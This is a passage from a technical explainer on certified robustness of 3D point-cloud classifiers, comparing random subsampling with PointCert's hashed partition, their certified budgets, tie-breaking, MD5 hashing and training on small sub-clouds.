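The theorem guarantees the label of the ideal classifier, but a real system votes over N sub-clouds and draws new ones for every cloud it receives, so it may return a label in one run and abstain on the same cloud in the next.

The difference appears when an attack comes close to the limit. Suppose again that the true shares are 70% and 20% and that the certificate covers 33 modified points. If an attacker modifies 33 points and the base classifier is the worst one possible, the true shares become about 47% and 43%, so the ideal classifier still returns the original label. When a system draws 10,000 sub-clouds from the attacked cloud, that label leads by about 408 votes on average, but the lead must be about 455 to keep the bounds from crossing, so the system will abstain in roughly two runs out of three.

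An attacker who stays within the budget can therefore leave the system without a label, even though the certificate is correct. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on what the system does in that case.

A defender who needs only a label can abstain less often. For prediction, Jia and colleagues use a separate test that compares the counts of the top two labels and ignores the rest. In the example, it requires a lead of about 370 votes, so the system would answer in about two runs out of three. The chance of returning a label that differs from the ideal classifier's is still at most α.

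Dropping abstention would be riskier. If the attacker modifies 36 points, the most that could be certified if the vote shares were known exactly, the ideal classifier's lead can shrink to 0.4% of the votes. A vote over 10,000 sampled subsets would then put the wrong label ahead about one time in three.

With abstention, a guarantee for the ideal classifier also holds for the real one, except with a small probability of error. Suppose the system certifies a cloud and later receives an attacked version within the budget. It can return a different label only if one of the two samples was misleading, which has probability at most 2α if the attacker cannot predict the second draw. However, the attacker can try again, and each submission brings a new draw with its own small chance of error.

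With a hashed partition, the theorem applies directly to the classifier actually run, and rerunning it on the same cloud gives the same label and budget. Lowering α cannot give random subsampling these properties, because it makes wrong certificates rarer but abstentions more common.

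## Hashed partition: one point, one or two votes

A cloud split into 400 disjoint parts has at most 400 sub-clouds, so the base classifier can label them all and the vote counts are exact. Zhang and colleagues set three goals for the split: a changed point should affect few parts, a given point should always go to the same part, and the parts should contain similar numbers of points. The theorem depends on only the first two, but the third matters for accuracy because the base classifier is more likely to mislabel a part with very few points.

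### From coordinates to a vote

Their method, PointCert, labels a cloud in five steps:

1. For each point, write every coordinate as a string of characters, along with any further values such as colour, and join the strings into one.
2. Apply a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any string into a large whole number. The default is MD5, whose output is a 128-bit number.
3. Divide this number by m and keep the remainder, which is the number of the point's part.
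4. Run the base classifier, trained on parts of this kind, on every non-empty part and count the labels.
5. Return the label with the most votes. If several labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed numbering of the labels.

For example, the point (0.5, −0.25, 0.1) becomes the string "0.5-0.250.1". If the hash of this string were 1,234,567 and m were 400, the remainder would be 167, so the point would go to part 167. Real MD5 values have up to 39 digits, so all 400 remainders are almost equally likely.

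Zhang and colleagues use m = 400 parts by default. Their ModelNet40 clouds have 10,000 points, so each part gets 25 points on average and an empty part is extremely unlikely. In a cloud of 1,024 points, about 31 of the 400 parts would be empty and cast no vote.

PointCert breaks ties by label number. Voting classifiers usually break them at random, but that would make the result depend on chance again. The base classifier must also return the same label whenever it receives the same part, so a network that makes random choices while it runs would need a fixed seed.

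Levine and Feizi (2020) had already used this kind of vote to defend against poisoned training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split a training set with a hash function, train one classifier on each part and return the most common label, with the same rule for ties. Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. With 3,000 parts, they certified the correct label for half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against any 509 insertions or deletions. PointCert instead partitions the input to be classified, so one trained network can label all the parts.

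### Why a point's place in the list won't do

The simplest way to split a scan's points would be to assign them in file order, with the first point going to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on, returning to part 1 after part 400. This would make the parts as equal in size as possible. But if an attacker deletes the first point, every later point moves up one place and lands in a different part. All 400 parts change, so the attacker may control all 400 votes. Shuffling the file could have the same effect, even though the set of points is unchanged and the perturbation size is zero.

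Sorting the points by their coordinates first would solve the problem of shuffling, but an attacker could still add a point that comes first in the sorted order and again shift all the others by one. Levine and Feizi do split by sorted order in one version of their defense, where the attacker can change the labels of training images but not the images themselves, and so can't affect the order. In a point cloud, the attacker can change the coordinates that determine the order.

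The assignment must therefore depend on the point alone. Levine and Feizi state this condition for training samples, each of which must stay in the same part when other samples, their number or their order change. A hash of the coordinates satisfies this condition. When an attacker deletes one point, the other 9,999 keep their coordinates, and therefore their hash values and parts.

*AGNNCert* (2025) applies the same vote to graphs, such as a network of user accounts, and hashes the node numbers. This works if each node keeps its number when others are added or removed. User accounts can do this, but points have only their coordinates to identify them.

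The graph method also pads the node numbers with zeros to a fixed length before joining them. Without padding, different points can produce the same string. For example, (1, 12, 5) and (11, 2, 5) both give "1125". This is harmless for PointCert because the two points go to the same part. It would be an error, however, to write the same coordinate as "0.5" one time and "0.50" another, because the hash could then send an unchanged point to two different parts. Preprocessing that changes coordinates before the hash has the same effect on a much larger scale.

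### The impact factor

Zhang and colleagues define the impact factor of an operation as the largest number of parts it can change when applied to one point. Adding or deleting a point changes one part, so the factor is 1. Modifying a point can change two, the part it leaves and the part it enters, so the factor is 2. With 400 parts, a point moved at random stays in the same part only about once in 400 times, and an attacker can easily avoid those moves.

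An attack of size r that mixes the operations also changes at most 2r parts. Suppose the attacked cloud is missing u original points and has v new ones. Each of these u + v points belongs to one part, so the attack changes at most u + v parts. The perturbation size r is the larger of u and v, so u + v is at most 2r. Pure modification reaches this limit because u and v both equal r.

The number of votes one change can affect depends on how the defender forms the parts. In *AGNNCert*, a new edge in a graph changes at most one subgraph's vote, but a new node that arrives with three edges can change three votes if the defender splits the graph by edges. An attacker could then use up the tolerated number of vote changes with one well-connected fake account. The paper's second method puts all the outgoing edges of a node into the same subgraph, so a new node can change at most one vote. *Improved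 Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead lets several base classifiers use each training sample, so one poisoned sample can affect several votes.

### From votes to a budget

The winner has V_A votes, another label i has V_i votes, and τ is the impact factor. An attacker who changes r points affects at most τr parts. In the worst case, all τr votes move from the winner to label i, leaving the winner with V_A − τr votes and label i with V_i + τr.

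Let b_i be 1 if label i comes before the winner in the numbering, and 0 otherwise. A rival with b_i = 1 wins a tie, so the winner must stay at least one vote ahead of it. The label is safe if, for every rival,

V_A − τr ≥ V_i + τr + b_i.

Solving for r and rounding down to a whole number of points gives the certified budget:

r = ⌊(V_A − max(V_i + b_i)) / (2τ)⌋,

where the maximum runs over all labels except the winner. The 2 in the denominator is there because each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, one vote lost and one gained by the rival.

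The same formula covers empty parts. If the attacker adds a point to an empty part, the rival may gain a vote, but the winner loses none. If the attacker deletes the only point in a part, the winner may lose a vote, but the rival gains none. Either change reduces the lead by at most one vote.

Suppose m = 400 and the winner has 280 votes, the runner-up has 80, and the other 40 are scattered. The runner-up would win a tie, so the effective lead is 280 − (80 + 1) = 199. The budget against additions or deletions is 199/2 = 99.5, rounded down to 99 points. The budget against modifications or a mix is 199/4 = 49.75, rounded down to 49. The table gives the worst possible vote at these budgets and at one point beyond them.

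| Points changed | Parts changed, at most | Winner, at least | Runner-up, at most | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 added or deleted | 99 | 181 | 179 | certain to hold |
| 100 added or deleted | 100 | 180 | 180 | can change, on the tie-break |
| 49 modified | 98 | 182 | 178 | certain to hold |
| 50 modified | 100 | 180 | 180 | can change, on the tie-break |

If the winner came first in the numbering instead, it would win a 180 to 180 tie, and the budgets would be 100 and 50. The tie-break never changes a budget by more than one point.

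The formula also limits the budget to about m/2 for additions and deletions and m/4 for modifications. With 400 parts and a unanimous vote, the budgets are 200 and 100 if the winner has the first label number, and 199 and 99 otherwise. To raise this limit, a defender has to use more parts, each with fewer points.

In a hashed partition, the deletion budget equals the addition budget. A part that loses one of its 25 points still votes, but the base classifier has not labeled the remaining 24 points as a set before, so in the worst case the vote could go to the rival class. Under random subsampling, the deletion budget is larger because deletion only destroys subsets.

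For mixed attacks, the formula can understate what the classifier withstands. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by u + v, the number of items that appear in only one of the two sets, so a modification counts as two. By that measure, the example is safe whenever u + v is at most 99. An attacker who adds 60 points and deletes 39 changes at most 99 parts and cannot change the label, even though the perturbation size is 60 and the budget for mixed attacks covers only 49. A defender who knows something about the likely balance of additions and deletions could use this finer condition without extra work.

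### Tightness

Zhang and colleagues prove that no larger budget is possible without assumptions about the base classifier. As in the proof for random subsampling, they construct a base classifier and an attack that together succeed with one more point than the budget.

The base classifier gives the original parts labels that produce the observed vote. For an addition attack with budget r, the attacker picks r + 1 parts that voted for the winner and adds one point to each. The base classifier then gives every altered part to the strongest rival. In the example, this switches 100 votes, and the rival wins the 180 to 180 tie. For a modification attack, the attacker pairs up parts that voted for the winner and moves a point from one part of each pair to the other, so moving 50 points switches 100 votes.

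Such a base classifier can always exist because no altered part is identical to an original part that needs a different label. Every point in part 167 has a hash with remainder 167, before and after the attack, so part 167 can never equal part 168. For deletion, the printed proof omits a condition: each attacked part must contain at least two points, because a part that loses its only point casts no vote for the rival. This rarely matters with 25 points per part, but in a sparse cloud with many single-point parts, the true deletion budget could be slightly larger than the formula gives.

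The worst case is also more plausible here than under random subsampling, where a new point's position has to mislead the base classifier in every subset that contains the point. In a hashed partition, each new point has to mislead the classifier in only one part of about 25 points, and an attacker who knows the hash function knows which points those are. Misleading the classifier on such a part should be no harder than on the whole clouds in Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack, although the theorem's attacker must also push all the altered parts towards the same wrong label. PointCert's certificates are therefore probably closer to the classifier's true limits than those from random subsampling, but this is an inference that only attacks designed for the partition could test.

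### Why a broken hash function is good enough

Cryptographers consider MD5 broken. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) reports that an ordinary computer of the time could find a collision, two inputs with the same hash value, in ten seconds or less. It rules out MD5 for digital signatures and any other use that depends on collisions being hard to find. Recovering an input from its hash value is still very hard, taking about 2¹²³ operations with the best attack it cites.

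Neither fact affects the certificate, because the proof already assumes the attacker can put each new point in any part. The attacker can do this without breaking MD5, by trying slightly different positions until the remainder is the one they want. With 400 parts this takes about 400 attempts on average, even with a perfect hash function. Changing the last decimal place of a coordinate is enough to produce a new hash value, so the attacker can choose both a point's approximate position and its part.

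Collisions would not help an attacker anyway, because two points with the same hash value go to the same part, where together they can change only one vote. An attacker can change the most votes with a given number of points by spreading them over as many parts as possible.

The guarantee therefore needs only a fixed rule that depends on the point alone. Levine and Feizi use the sum of an image's pixel values as their hash, and their certificates are just as valid even though anyone can control that sum by brightening a pixel. Turner and Chen advise that any application using MD5 should state what security it expects from it, and a hashed partition needs none.

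### Even parts and accuracy

The choice of hash function affects how many votes the correct label receives. Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a simpler rule that takes the mean of a point's coordinates, reads its first four digits as a number and keeps the remainder after division by m. With 400 parts, for example, a mean with the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the number 1,234 and the remainder 34. MD5 produced parts that varied less in size, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its higher certified accuracy to this.

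The simpler rule assigns 25 of the 10,000 four-digit numbers to each of the 400 parts, but the sizes of the parts can depend on the object's shape, because the mean coordinates of the points on a chair or a lamp aren't spread evenly over those numbers. MD5 removes this dependence, though the parts still vary in size. When 10,000 points fall into 400 parts at random, the sizes have a standard deviation of about 5, and roughly 95% of parts contain between 15 and 35 points.

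The experiment cannot show that size alone explains the result, because the two rules also group points differently. Points whose means have the same four digits lie in a thin slab between two parallel planes, so each part under the simpler rule consists of a few slices of the object. MD5 scatters neighbouring points across parts, so each part is a rough sample of the whole surface. A base classifier may well be less accurate on slices than on samples of the same size.

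Levine and Feizi tested the effect of size more cleanly, although with training images. In the version of their defense that can use sorted order, they compared parts of exactly equal size with parts from their pixel-sum hash. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, equal sizes raised the individual classifiers' average accuracy from 78.6% to 80.8%. The number of label changes that the vote provably survived for at least half of the test images rose from 460 to 485, and with 3,000 parts it rose from 606 to 645. The gains on two other image collections were much smaller, and the vote's accuracy without an attack hardly changed on any of them.

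Their explanation is that a classifier's error falls steeply with the first few examples and then levels off. A part that is ten examples short therefore loses more accuracy than a part with ten extra gains, so uneven sizes lower the average accuracy. The same reasoning should apply to points in a part, since a network gains more from the tenth point on a chair than from the thirtieth.

Any rule that assigns each point without looking at the others will produce uneven parts for some point clouds. A rule that evens them out has to look at the other points, which lets a single change affect many parts. Judging by the image results, the loss from uneven parts is modest, at most about 6% of the budget on MNIST.

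Zhang and colleagues suggest better hash functions as future work. The budget formula depends only on the votes and the impact factor, so a new hash function that still puts each point in one part can raise the budget only by increasing the votes for the correct label. One candidate is a rule that divides space into a fine grid and numbers the cells so that neighbouring cells belong to different parts. It would satisfy the theorem, as MD5 does, and might give each part a more even sample of the surface.

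## Point budgets of the two methods at equal subset size

A certificate depends on the share of the vote that an attacker can reach, not the number of sub-clouds. If both methods use sub-clouds of the same size, one changed point reaches the same share, and random subsampling has the larger budget under the two theorems for the same vote gap. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the better results of their partition to the number of sub-clouds that one changed point can reach, which is one or two in a partition but can be many under random subsampling. The budget comparison here is calculated from the two theorems and is not a published result, and the partition performed better in the published measurements.

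Comparing the two methods requires sub-clouds of equal size because, at a given vote gap, smaller sub-clouds raise the budget under either method. The m parts of a partition contain n/m points on average, so random subsampling should draw k = n/m points. For a cloud of 10,000 points split into 400 parts, k is 25.

### One point and its share of the vote

A given point lies in a fraction k/n of all k-point subsets, here 25/10,000, or 1/400. If the defender draws 10,000 sub-clouds, the point appears in 25 of them on average. In a partition it appears in one of the 400 parts, which is also 0.25% of the vote. Drawing a million sub-clouds would put the point in about 2,500 of them, and its share would still be 0.25%.

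The budgets differ because of what an attacker can do with a vote after reaching it and how the changes to several points combine. Touching many subsets instead of one makes no difference in itself.

### The budget as a function of the vote gap

The vote gap is g, and the average number of changed points in a sub-cloud is x = k·r/n, where r is the number of changed points in the whole cloud. It follows that r = x·n/k. Since n/k equals m here, r can be expressed in units of n/k for both methods, and in the example this unit is 400 points.

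When k is much smaller than n, sampling without replacement is almost the same as sampling with replacement. The share of subsets that avoid r given points is then about (1 − r/n)^k, the expression that Jia and colleagues use for bagging. For small r/n this is close to e^(−x). Adding r points multiplies the number of subsets by about (1 + r/n)^k, or e^x. Putting these into Liu and colleagues' three conditions gives

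- for modification, 2·(1 − e^(−x)) < g, so the budget is x = −ln(1 − g/2);
- for addition, e^x − 1 < g, so the budget is x = ln(1 + g);
- for deletion, 1 − e^(−x) < g, so the budget is x = −ln(1 − g).

With hashed partitioning, the winning class leads by g·m votes. Ignoring the tie-break and rounding, the budget is g·m/(2τ) points, where τ is the impact factor. This is g·m/4 points for modification and g·m/2 points for addition or deletion.

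| Attack | Random subsampling | Hashed partition | Ratio at a small gap | Ratio at a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | −ln(1 − g/2) | g/4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Addition | ln(1 + g) | g/2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Deletion | −ln(1 − g) | g/2 | 2 | no limit |

The approximations are close to the exact values. At g = 0.5 in the example, they give random subsampling budgets of 115, 162 and 277 points, and the exact conditions give 114, 163 and 273.

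### Where the factor of two comes from

When the gap is small, random subsampling certifies twice as many points as hashed partitioning against each of the three attacks. The reason for this is different for modification than for the other two attacks.

Under random subsampling, an attacker who modifies one point replaces 1/400 of the subsets with new ones. At worst the winner loses 1/400 of the vote and the rival gains as much, so the gap shrinks by 2/400. In a partition the modified point can switch the votes of two parts, which shrinks the gap by 4/400.

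The difference arises because every random sub-cloud has exactly k points, so one that loses a point drops out of the vote. A hashed part that loses a point votes again with its remaining 24 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, likewise count a modification twice when a hash function splits a training set into disjoint parts.

Under hashed partitioning, adding or deleting a point changes only one part, but that part's vote can switch from the winner to the rival, which shrinks the lead by two votes. Under random subsampling, adding a point can only increase the rival's votes, and deleting one can only reduce the winner's. Either change shrinks the lead by about 1/400 of the original vote, compared with 2/400 under hashed partitioning.

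### Overlapping changes

As the number of modified points grows, more random subsets contain two or more of them. One modified point is enough to give the attacker control of a subset, so a second one in the same subset adds nothing. For 100 modified points and k = 25, the shares of subsets containing each point add up to 25%, but only 22% of the subsets contain at least one modified point. For 273 modified points, the shares add up to 68%, but just under half of the subsets contain a modified point.

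Under random subsampling, an attacker cannot prevent several changed points from falling in the same subset, since any set of r points overlaps in the same number of subsets. In a partition, the attacker can avoid this overlap by placing each change in a different part. As the vote approaches unanimity, the ratio of random subsampling's point budget to partitioning's therefore rises from 2 to 2.8 for modification and without limit for deletion.

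When points are added, overlap helps the attacker because the added points also form subsets with one another. The first added point creates new subsets equal to 0.25% of the cloud's original number, and the 280th creates about 0.5%. The budget for addition is therefore ln(1 + g), which is smaller than g, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

### Every attack the partition survives

The partition's budget against mixed attacks can understate the changes it withstands. A fairer test counts the u original points that are missing and the v points that are new. The partition keeps its label as long as u + v is at most half the winning label's lead, or g·m/2.

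Random subsampling also withstands every such attack if the vote shares are known and equal for the two methods. The perturbation size r is the larger of u and v, so it is at most u + v. The changed points touch a fraction of at most r·k/n of the subsets, which equals r/m and is therefore at most g/2. This satisfies the modification condition, except in exact ties, and a modification certificate covers any mix of operations. The only approximation in this argument is setting k equal to n/m.

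The reverse is false. With a gap of 0.5, random subsampling withstands 114 modifications, but that many modifications can change 228 parts and overturn the partition's vote. Both theorems are tight, so no proof can remove the difference without assuming something about the base classifier.

### A cloud of 10,000 points

In practice, a defender using random subsampling has to estimate the vote shares, which reduces the usable gap. The table applies both theorems to clouds of 10,000 points with k = 25 and m = 400. The estimates use 40 labels and an error probability of 0.0001, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

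| Votes | Method | Guaranteed gap | Modified | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 20% | Random subsampling, 10,000 draws | 0.46 | 103 | 152 | 243 |
| 70% to 20% | Random subsampling, 400 draws | 0.29 | 61 | about 100 | 133 |
| 70% to 20% | Hashed partition | 0.50 | 49 | 99 | 99 |
| Unanimous | Random subsampling, 10,000 draws | 0.997 | 272 | 280 | about 2,118 |
| Unanimous | Hashed partition | 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

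The partition's 70-to-20 budgets assume that the runner-up wins ties, and its unanimous budgets assume that the winner does.

With 10,000 draws, random subsampling certifies about twice as many modifications as the partition, about 1.5 times as many additions, and almost 2.5 times as many deletions. With 400 draws, which gives both methods the same number of votes, most of this lead disappears. The budgets for addition are then nearly equal, because the loss from estimation cancels subsampling's advantage at this vote gap.

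The partition also does better in close votes. Suppose two labels split the vote 54% to 46%, a gap of 0.08. With 10,000 draws, random subsampling can guarantee a gap of only about 0.034, which certifies 6 modifications or 13 additions. The partition has 216 votes against 184 and certifies 7 modifications or 15 additions, even if a tie would go to the second label. With 10,000 draws, random subsampling certifies more once the gap exceeds roughly 0.1.

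Each budget reaches its limit when the vote is unanimous. Chen and colleagues describe the limit for bagging as the number of training samples that can influence more than half of the classifiers, and the same rule explains the two limits for modification. In the partition, 100 modifications can change half of the 400 parts. Under random subsampling, the subsets overlap, so 273 modifications leave slightly more than half of them unchanged. Estimation from 10,000 draws lowers this limit to 272.

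No improvement to the base classifier could therefore bring the partition to the 103 modifications that random subsampling certifies with a 70-to-20 vote.

### Whether the two methods would get the same votes

The comparison assumes that both methods use the same base classifier and that its vote shares are the same on both kinds of sub-cloud. The second assumption is reasonable if the hash function is good. An ideal hash function would send each point to a random part, independently of the others, so a part that receives 25 points would be a uniformly random set of 25 points, as in random subsampling.

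Parts vary in size, however, and uneven sizes probably lower the base classifier's average accuracy slightly, which would favour random subsampling a little.

The partition's vote also depends on chance, because the hash function fixes one set of 400 parts for each cloud. If the true shares over all random subsets are 70% and 20%, and the parts vote roughly independently, the winner's lead has a standard deviation of about 16 votes around its average of 200. A deviation of that size changes the modification budget by about four points in either direction. The certificate is still exact for the votes that the parts cast, and the deviations should mostly average out over a whole test set.

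Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for equal vote shares from another setting. They compared ordinary bagging with a version that forms training subsets by hashing, and the two were about equally accurate when nobody had attacked the data. The hashed version's accuracy also varied less between runs with different hash functions. But their subsets contained training examples, and they trained a separate classifier on each subset, so the result applies to point clouds only by analogy.

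Zhang and colleagues found that when k is very small, random subsampling tolerates more changed points than their partition but is much less accurate on clean clouds. This counts against the assumption, because if it is still true at k = 25, the two methods did not get the same votes in their experiments, or one of them abstained more often. But the assumption does not have to hold exactly. To match the partition's 49, 99 and 99 points in the 70-to-20 example, random subsampling needs guaranteed gaps of only about 0.23, 0.28 and 0.22, roughly half the partition's 0.50.

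### Pixels stay where they are

Images can test this explanation because their pixels have fixed positions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide an image's pixels into disjoint sets by position, train a separate network on each set and let the networks vote. Changing a pixel's colour does not move the pixel to another set, so each modification affects one vote instead of two. For a gap of g, the budget is therefore g/2, twice that of a partitioned point cloud.

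The paper compares this defense with Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which blanks out all but a few random pixels. Ablation's condition has the same form as the modification condition for random subsampling, which gives −ln(1 − g/2). At equal subset size, this defense and ablation should therefore have almost the same budget when the gap is small, and ablation's budget should be at most 39% larger when the vote is unanimous.

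Hammoudeh and Lowd found the two methods nearly tied when the networks take a plain vote. They report the median certified budget over all test images, with misclassified images ranked lowest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the median was 11 pixels for the partition and 10 for ablation with the better of two certificates. On MNIST it was 9 for the partition and 10 for ablation. Adding a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels, raised the partition's median to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST.

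These results fit the arithmetic but don't test it, because the two methods used subsets of different sizes. At the settings with the best medians, the CIFAR-10 partition had 115 sets of about 9 pixels, while ablation kept 15 pixels. On MNIST, the sets had about 13 pixels and ablation kept 25. With subsets of equal size, a unanimous plain vote would certify more pixels with ablation, but at these CIFAR-10 settings it certifies 57 with the partition and about 45 with ablation.

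The base classifiers also differed. Each network in the partition always receives the same pixel positions and can specialise in them, while ablation uses one network for every random selection. Hammoudeh and Lowd also spaced each set's pixels regularly across the image, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random sets. At settings where both methods had a median budget of 10 pixels, the partition labelled 75.0% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and ablation 64.7%. A partition can therefore make up for a smaller budget at a given vote gap if its design produces larger gaps.

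Networks have less opportunity to specialise on point clouds, because the parts MD5 produces do not correspond to particular regions of the object.

### What the partition gets in return

In return for its smaller budgets, the partition has no error probability, an advantage that Chen and colleagues also claim for hashing in bagging.

With a 70-to-20 vote from 10,000 draws, random subsampling certifies about 103 modifications at an error probability of α = 10⁻⁴ and about 97 at α = 10⁻¹². The partition certifies 49 with no chance of error. For equal sub-clouds and equal vote shares, removing the remaining one-in-a-trillion chance of a wrong certificate therefore roughly halves the number of certified modifications, but the partition also needs only 400 votes and never abstains.

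## Costs in clean accuracy and in classifier passes

Both theorems derive the certified perturbation size from the vote gap, which depends on how well the base classifier labels very small clouds. PointGuard's default sub-clouds have 16 points and PointCert's have about 25. Few networks classify such small clouds well, so the defenses lose accuracy on clean clouds. The defender also has to run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times for every cloud.

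### Why a standard network fails on small sub-clouds

PointNet usually trains on clouds of 1,024 points or more. *APSNet* (2022), a paper on thinning out point clouds, tests such a network on ModelNet40, where it labelled 90.1% of the complete clouds correctly. With only 32 points per cloud, accuracy depended on the sampling method, and the weakest method gave 55.2%. Methods that ignore the classifier, such as random choice, did consistently worse than learned ones. In a similar test in *SAMBLE* (2025), the three weakest methods gave between 16% and 27% at 32 points. The gap between the two papers' results suggests that the loss depends heavily on how the network was trained.

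Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in distribution between sub-clouds and the training clouds. In the simplest version of PointNet, the difference arises at the max pooling step. Removing points can lower a feature's maximum but never raise it, so a 16-point cloud gives lower pooled values than the full cloud, and the final layers were not trained on such values. The problem in DGCNN is that a point's nearest neighbours in a 16-point cloud may lie on the other side of the object, so features that described a small patch of surface in the full cloud can span most of the shape.

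Some of the loss goes away if the network trains on small clouds. In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) trained a separate PointNet for each of several cloud sizes, using random subsets of ModelNet40 clouds, and tested each network on subsets of the same size. Accuracy was 89.2% with all 1,024 points, 77.0% with 32 and 65.8% with 16. The remaining loss is probably due to a lack of information, since 16 points may not be enough to tell a desk from a table.

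A rough calculation shows how much the special training matters for a certificate. Suppose the base classifier's votes on a cloud match the 32-point averages, 55% correct without the training and 77% with it, and all the wrong votes go to one rival class. The vote gap is then 0.10 without the training and 0.54 with it. For a cloud of 2,048 points under random subsampling, the budget rises from 3 modified points to 19. The two accuracies come from different papers, so the example gives only the scale of the effect.

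### Training on sub-clouds

Liu and colleagues train the network on one random k-point subset of each training cloud in a batch, drawing a new subset each time a cloud is reused. Zhang and colleagues instead divide every training cloud into m parts with the same hash function they use later, and give each part the label of the whole cloud. They reserve half of ModelNet40's 9,843 training clouds for the base classifier, which gives about two million labelled parts at m = 400.

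At k = 16, PointGuard also trains on far fewer points than PointCert. One pass over the training set covers 9,843 sub-clouds for PointGuard, or about 157,000 points. For PointCert, it covers about 49 million points, because every point of every training cloud belongs to a part.

Both papers report that certified accuracy improves, and Liu and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but they plot it as curves and give no number for it. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, a later paper, also trains on its own kind of sub-cloud, on the grounds that a network without this training may rely on global features that a sub-cloud lacks.

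Voting over many subsets recovers more of the accuracy than classifying just one. With subsets of k = 16 points, Liu and colleagues certify the correct label for 73.4% of ModelNet40 clouds against the deletion of 50 points, so accuracy on clean clouds must be at least that high. Dovrat and colleagues' network, which classifies a single 16-point subset, was right 65.8% of the time. The implementations differ, but voting should help if many errors come from unlucky draws, because those errors scatter over several labels and lose the vote. Voting does not help when the network makes the same error on most subsets of a cloud, such as labeling a chair as a stool.

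Choosing the points more cleverly would help far more. Dovrat and colleagues reached 76.7% at 16 points with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen, and 85.6% with a network that learns which points to keep. Neither method works directly in a certified vote, because both select points based on the whole cloud, so one added point could change every sub-cloud.

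### A classifier that someone else has trained

Training on sub-clouds is possible only for whoever trains the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a model provider, who has the data and computing power to train a base classifier, from a customer who wants certified labels. They test three arrangements:

- The provider trains a standard classifier on whole clouds, and the customer runs it on hashed parts as it is.
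- The provider trains the classifier on hashed parts, as described above.
- The provider trains a standard classifier, and the customer puts a completion network in front of it. This network receives a part of about 25 points and outputs an estimate of the whole cloud, which the classifier then labels.

Training on parts gave the highest certified accuracy, followed by the completion network and then the standard classifier alone. The theorem covers all three because the completion network and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

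To train the completion network, the customer needs clouds but not necessarily labels. Write P for the original cloud and Q for the network's output. The first part of the loss is the Chamfer distance, averaged over the training parts:

L_p = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q in Q} min_{p in P} ‖q − p‖ + (1/|P|) · Σ_{p in P} min_{q in Q} ‖p − q‖.

The first sum penalises output points that lie off the object. A network could make it zero by placing every point on the same chair leg, so the second sum penalises parts of the object that the output doesn't cover.

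A small Chamfer distance doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise the result, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They add a second term, L_c, the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the completed clouds that have labels. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The full loss is

L_p + λ · L_c,

with a default weight of λ = 0.0005. The weight is small partly because the terms have different scales. A blind guess among 40 labels has a cross-entropy of about 3.7, which at this weight adds only 0.0018 to the loss, while the Chamfer distance measures positions in a cube of side 2.

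Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 on L_c. Certified accuracy rose with the weight at first and then fell. They explain the fall by the poor shapes that the network produces when the weight is too large. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vote uses only the labels, and a badly shaped chair does no harm if the classifier still labels it a chair. Overfitting may also contribute. By default only a quarter of the customer's clouds, about 1,230, have labels, and a large weight on L_c rewards the network for whatever gets those particular clouds classified correctly. Their finding that more labels raise certified accuracy fits this account, as does the benefit of starting from a completion network already trained on eight classes of ShapeNet, another collection of object models.

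Minimising L_c by gradient descent requires the classifier's internal parameters. A customer who can only send clouds to the provider's interface doesn't have them, and estimating gradients from the answers alone would take very many queries. Zhang and colleagues instead have the customer train a stand-in for the classifier by distillation. The customer sends its own clouds to the interface and collects the classifier's scores for each label. It divides the scores by a "temperature" of 20, which evens out the resulting probabilities so that they carry more information about the less likely labels, and trains the stand-in to reproduce them. The customer then trains the completion network against the stand-in.

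Certified accuracy was similar to that with full access, and remained high when the provider's classifier and the customer's stand-in had different architectures. The method needs an interface that returns scores, but many return only a label. Voting through the interface also takes many queries, 400 for each cloud. The customer can avoid these queries by voting with the stand-in, but the certificate then applies to the stand-in's label.

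Completion would also work for random subsampling, but it would take more compute there, because the completion network would have to run on each of 10,000 sub-clouds.

### How large to make the sub-clouds

Larger sub-clouds are easier to classify, but each changed point then appears in a larger share of them. Liu and colleagues compared sub-clouds of k = 8, 16 and 128 points, drawn from clouds of 2,048. Accuracy on clean clouds rose with k, but certified accuracy fell to zero at smaller attack sizes. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 169, 86 and 10 modifications, respectively.

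Zhang and colleagues also found that fewer, larger parts gave better clean accuracy and less robustness. They tested m = 200, 400, 600 and 800, which on 10,000-point clouds means parts of about 50, 25, 17 and 12 points. The choice of network mattered less, and PointNet and DGCNN reached nearly the same certified accuracy. DGCNN's advantage lies in local detail, and 25 points spread over an object don't contain much of it.

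The table gives a rough estimate of the trade-off by listing Dovrat and colleagues' accuracies beside the largest modification budget that each theorem allows for a cloud of 10,000 points. The budgets assume a unanimous vote and, for random subsampling, exact knowledge of the vote shares.

| Points per sub-cloud | Accuracy on one sub-cloud | Random subsampling, at most | Hashed partition, at most |
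|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45.8% | 829 | 312 |
| 16 | 65.8% | 423 | 156 |
| 32 | 77.0% | 213 | 78 |
| 64 | 81.5% | 107 | 39 |
| 128 | 86.2% | 53 | 19 |
| 256 | 86.6% | 26 | 9 |

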